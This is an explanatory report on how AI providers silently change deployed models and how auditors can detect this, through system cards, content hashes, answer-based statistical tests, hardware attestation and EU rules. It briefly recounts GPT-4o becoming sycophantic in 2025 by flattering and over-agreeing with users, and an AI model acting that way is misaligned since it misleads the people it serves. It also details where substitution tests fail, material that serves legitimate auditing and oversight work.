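Some of the changes were large. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 55% to 71% with the June 2024 release. A model that improves this much at mathematics may also handle dangerous requests differently.

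DeepSeek published the date and new version for each of these updates, so they were not silent. Anyone who recorded the date of a test can look up which version they tested. But the log's ten entries describe gains in areas such as coding, writing and search, and none includes a refusal rate or any other safety result. Readers can therefore tell that an old safety test no longer applies, but not whether the new model is safer.

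In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat at yet another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July. The replacement name, deepseek-v4-flash, looks more specific, but on 31 July DeepSeek put a new version behind it too. The architecture and size were the same, but DeepSeek had redone the post-training, the late stage that usually includes safety training.

On 10 September DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash. Like Hugging Face's redirects, this keeps old programs running but gives them something other than what they requested. Customers who switched to the newest name, deepseek-flash, got another version on 17 October.

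### The GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is one of the most detailed safety reports in the study, but it doesn't identify the tested snapshot. It gives results for a fast model labelled gpt-5-main and a slower reasoning model labelled gpt-5-thinking. For example, on one test with known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers to 99.5% of requests about non-violent crime.

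An auditor trying to repeat that test through the API would find the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the system card that connects this name to the name of the tested model. The auditor could reasonably guess that the snapshot is the tested model or a closely related one, because its date matches the card's publication date.

It is even harder to know which model answered a ChatGPT user. When OpenAI released GPT-5, a program called a router chose a model for each question, and smaller models took over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models. The same question could therefore go to a different model a month later even if neither model had changed.

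OpenAI also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that gives gpt-5-thinking more computing power for each answer. It did not repeat the safety tests on this setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". That may be right, since the underlying model is the same, but it means OpenAI only inferred the safety results for the version that customers paid extra for.

Version changes also affected OpenAI's own comparisons. OpenAI tested the latest versions of older models such as o3 and warned that their scores might differ slightly from those published at launch.

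The card also reports that, on a difficult set of conversations, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI promised improvements, which would be good for users but would make some of the card's figures obsolete. Without the name of the tested snapshot, a later reader can't tell whether the published figures describe the model before or after the improvements.

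### Changes around the same weights

A fault that matters for safety may be outside the weights. Providers add a system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before the user's message. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, OpenAI withdrew the new version and edited the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. OpenAI considers such edits easy to make but more limited in effect than further training. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-4o the day before the edit would have tested a different system from the one in service afterwards.

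Providers also use filters, separate programs that inspect the request or the answer and can block it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not use the same filter. A dangerous request could therefore get an answer from one service and an error from the other, even when both run a model with identical weights.

DeepSeek made its app's safety check available to API customers in November 2026, but customers have to turn it on. A researcher who left it off would be testing the model with less protection than app users have. Conversely, a good safety result for the app doesn't cover a product that a developer builds without the check.

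The precision of the weights can also differ, which may affect refusals. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the precision of the models it serves. It offers OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision.

None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot their chatbot uses. The chatbot and the API can differ even when the provider is open about its updates. On 31 July 2026, for example, DeepSeek upgraded V4-Flash in the API but left the models in its app unchanged.

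### Newer system cards

More recent system cards show that naming a snapshot would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) gives the model an undated label, gpt-5.4-thinking, much as the GPT-5 card did. Anthropic's newest models raise a different difficulty, because the company sells the same weights under two names.

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A hash of the weights would be the same for both, so a reader couldn't use it to determine which safeguards a test included.

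For the previous pair, Anthropic assessed the alignment of Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5's would be similar because both used the same underlying model. This inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, such as deceiving users, but would be weaker for anything the safeguards affect.

Those safeguards can change which model answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a broad range of biology questions sent to Fable 5 went to an older model, Opus 4.8. An evaluator who sent Fable 5 such questions might measure Opus 4.8 for much of the test.

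Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 9 June and added a dated list of corrections two days later. The list records a change to the safeguard against using the model to develop rival AI systems, which now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. Readers can therefore see when the published description of the safeguards changed.

The scorecard's evidence on Anthropic dates from May 2026, before either of these cards was published, so the partial mark it gives Anthropic applies to Opus 4.7. Only a repeat of the scoring would show whether companies now routinely name the snapshot they tested.

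### Replicate's content hashes

Providers could identify their models much more precisely than they do. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents, and customers can still request older versions by their hashes. A safety laboratory can include the hash in its report. Abraham and Bucknall write that a customer who later requests the same hash gets exactly the files that the laboratory tested.

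Customers never receive the files, though, so they can't compute the hash themselves. The system protects against ordinary updates and mistakes, but a dishonest host could return the expected hash and run something else. It is still much better than an alias, and it shows that fixed, hash-identified versions are practical in a commercial service. A company that keeps its weights secret could do the same, since a hash doesn't reveal them.

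### Testing the answers

Outsiders who don't trust the provider can check whether the model has been swapped by examining its answers. A language model doesn't always give the same answer to a question, but it has a characteristic pattern of likely and unlikely answers. Swapping the model changes this pattern, and a statistical test can detect the change with enough answers.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a test for open-weight models. The auditor needs a genuine copy of the model on a local computer and proceeds as follows:

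1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the API, collecting one answer to each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy.
3. Score every answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely next words its words come, on average. (The score uses logarithms, so that a few very unusual words don't dominate.)
4. For each prompt, find the API answer's rank, which is the share of local answers with a lower score.
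5. Test whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the ranks should be evenly spread. If it runs another model, they tend to bunch together. The researchers measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r_1 to r_n are the ranks from lowest to highest. With four prompts, evenly spaced ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the smallest possible value, about 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the cut-off of roughly 0.46. The researchers set the cut-off so that a provider serving the right model has a 5% chance of failing.

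The table shows how often the test detected providers that secretly changed some or all of their answers, averaged over every share of altered answers from none to all.

| Secret change | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| A hidden system prompt that weakens refusals | 86–90% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 39–64% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 5–13% |

The test is good at finding the hidden prompt, which is probably the most dangerous of these changes. It is almost useless for detecting 8-bit copies, where its 5% detection rate is no higher than the false alarm rate.

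Zhu and colleagues also tested live services. They flagged a small Llama model in 96% of repeated trials at one provider, Nebius, and 99% at another, Novita. They flagged the same model in 9% of trials when they ran it on a different graphics card of their own. The two services therefore behaved differently from the local copy, but the test can't identify the cause, which could be as innocent as a different default setting.

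*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this ambiguity. Honest providers choose different temperatures (which control how random the answers are), discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts. The researchers reasoned that these settings shift all the answers a little, while a provider that sends some requests to a cheaper model produces a few answers that are very unusual for the advertised one.

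Their test, API-TAIL, gives each answer a score:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise measures how improbable the words are under the advertised model, which again has to run on the auditor's computer. The auditor finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit for this count, the researchers ran the genuine model with 16 to 19 acceptable combinations of settings, depending on the test, and took the highest count. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200. If a provider sent 10% of requests to another model, about 20 of the 200 answers would come from that model, and at least 8 would have to score above 3 to exceed the limit.

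On 26 services that appeared honest, API-TAIL's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

When the substitute was the advertised model's previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL almost never detected it in long answers. Its best detection rate was 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The same model from another provider was much easier to detect, so detection depends on how a substitute is set up as well as which model it is.

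Mei and colleagues also adapted the rank-based test to accept the same range of honest settings, and it then failed to detect any 10% substitution. That comparison favours their method, because Zhu and colleagues designed their test to compare a service with one known set-up. The original test is stricter and may be more useful for safety, because a provider can honestly use a system prompt or low-precision weights that still change how the model responds to a dangerous request. API-TAIL passed services with 4-bit weights almost every time when the answers were short.

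Both tests require the model's weights, so neither works on closed models such as GPT-5. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) instead ask a service for random digits and coin tosses. Models are bad at randomness in characteristic ways, so an auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. They cite a study of unofficial resellers in which a service sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

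This method detects even unintended differences. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, which the researchers attribute to differences in precision and software. It also uses the developer's API as the reference, so if OpenAI itself replaced GPT-5, comparing a reseller with OpenAI would not expose the change. An evaluator could save a set of answers on the day of a safety test and compare them with later ones, but only someone who had access to the tested version could do this.

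Testing may also break the provider's rules. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms do so explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses against building competing products. Abraham and Bucknall counted these clauses because a company could use them against evaluators, and cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access. That dispute was between two competitors, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university laboratory. A cautious researcher might still ask a lawyer before starting.

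### Hardware attestation

Some processors can provide stronger evidence than the answers do. They have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, to learn what the machine loaded.

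*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system of the same name, designed to let regulators monitor AI agents before release. The system runs the models inside protected areas of an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics card. It hashes the model's weights once per run and signs a record for every answer that links the weights, the input and the output.

A regulator checks the record in three steps:

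1. Verify the Intel and Nvidia signatures, which show that genuine protected hardware was running the expected software.
2. Compare the hash of the weights with that of the model the company claims to be using.
3. Recompute the hashes in the record to make sure that nobody has removed, added or reordered anything.

If everything matches, the regulator knows that a model with these weights produced this answer from this input, while the weights stay secret. A provider could offer customers the same proof after release. If a laboratory put the hash of the weights in its safety report, customers could check that each answer came from the tested model. None of the nine companies in the scorecard allows this check today.

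The proof would also cover some of the surrounding system. The signed input includes everything the model reads, so a changed system prompt would change the record. But a customer who doesn't know the hidden prompt couldn't check that part unless the provider published a hash of it. The proof would not cover a filter outside the protected area.

KNOX added less than 1% to the running time of the workloads. Duddu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the overhead of the protected hardware itself was below 7%. But the largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far too big for the single graphics card they used.

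The regulator has to trust Intel and Nvidia to make sound hardware and keep their signing keys safe. KNOX also depends on nobody physically attacking the machine. This is a serious weakness here, because a provider usually has or can arrange physical access to its own servers. Other researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that KNOX's guarantees would hold only once manufacturers have defended against such attacks.

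For now, attestation would catch accidental changes and make it much harder for a provider to switch models quietly. A determined provider with skilled engineers and access to the machines might still succeed.

### What EU law requires when a model changes

According to Abraham and Bucknall's summary, the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to provide documentation, be transparent and monitor their models after release, with additional obligations for models that pose systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice for these models adds measures on keeping documentation, monitoring models and reporting updates. A company's responsibilities therefore continue after it evaluates a model at launch.

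The rules are much less clear about which changes require a new evaluation. They use terms like "material change" and "substantial modification", usually without defining them by how the model behaves. European Commission guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training. A new system prompt requires no training, so it could never reach the threshold, however much it changed the model's answers.

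The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where companies test AI systems under supervision before selling them. Under Article 57, the authority must supply written proof of the activities and a report on the results. KNOX is designed to produce evidence for this stage. But if a company later alters the model or its safeguards, the sandbox report has the same weakness as a system card unless it identifies the tested version precisely enough for others to recognise it.

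Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague terms with three triggers:

| What happens | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| The model's abilities or refusals change beyond a set limit, or it gains a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| The provider changes a system prompt, filter, router or similar component | Record the change publicly within a fixed period |

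They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research or oversight. The numerical limits are still undecided. Companies would have an incentive to keep a model's behavior stable on the chosen prompts while it changed on others. Keeping the prompts secret or rotating them would reduce this problem.

The rule on components would be the easiest to introduce, because a provider knows when it has edited a system prompt and no one has to agree on a test. It would have covered OpenAI's 2025 edit to GPT-4o's prompt, which a threshold based on computing power would miss. Regulators would still depend on the provider to record every edit, since an outsider who noticed a change in the answers could not tell which component caused it.
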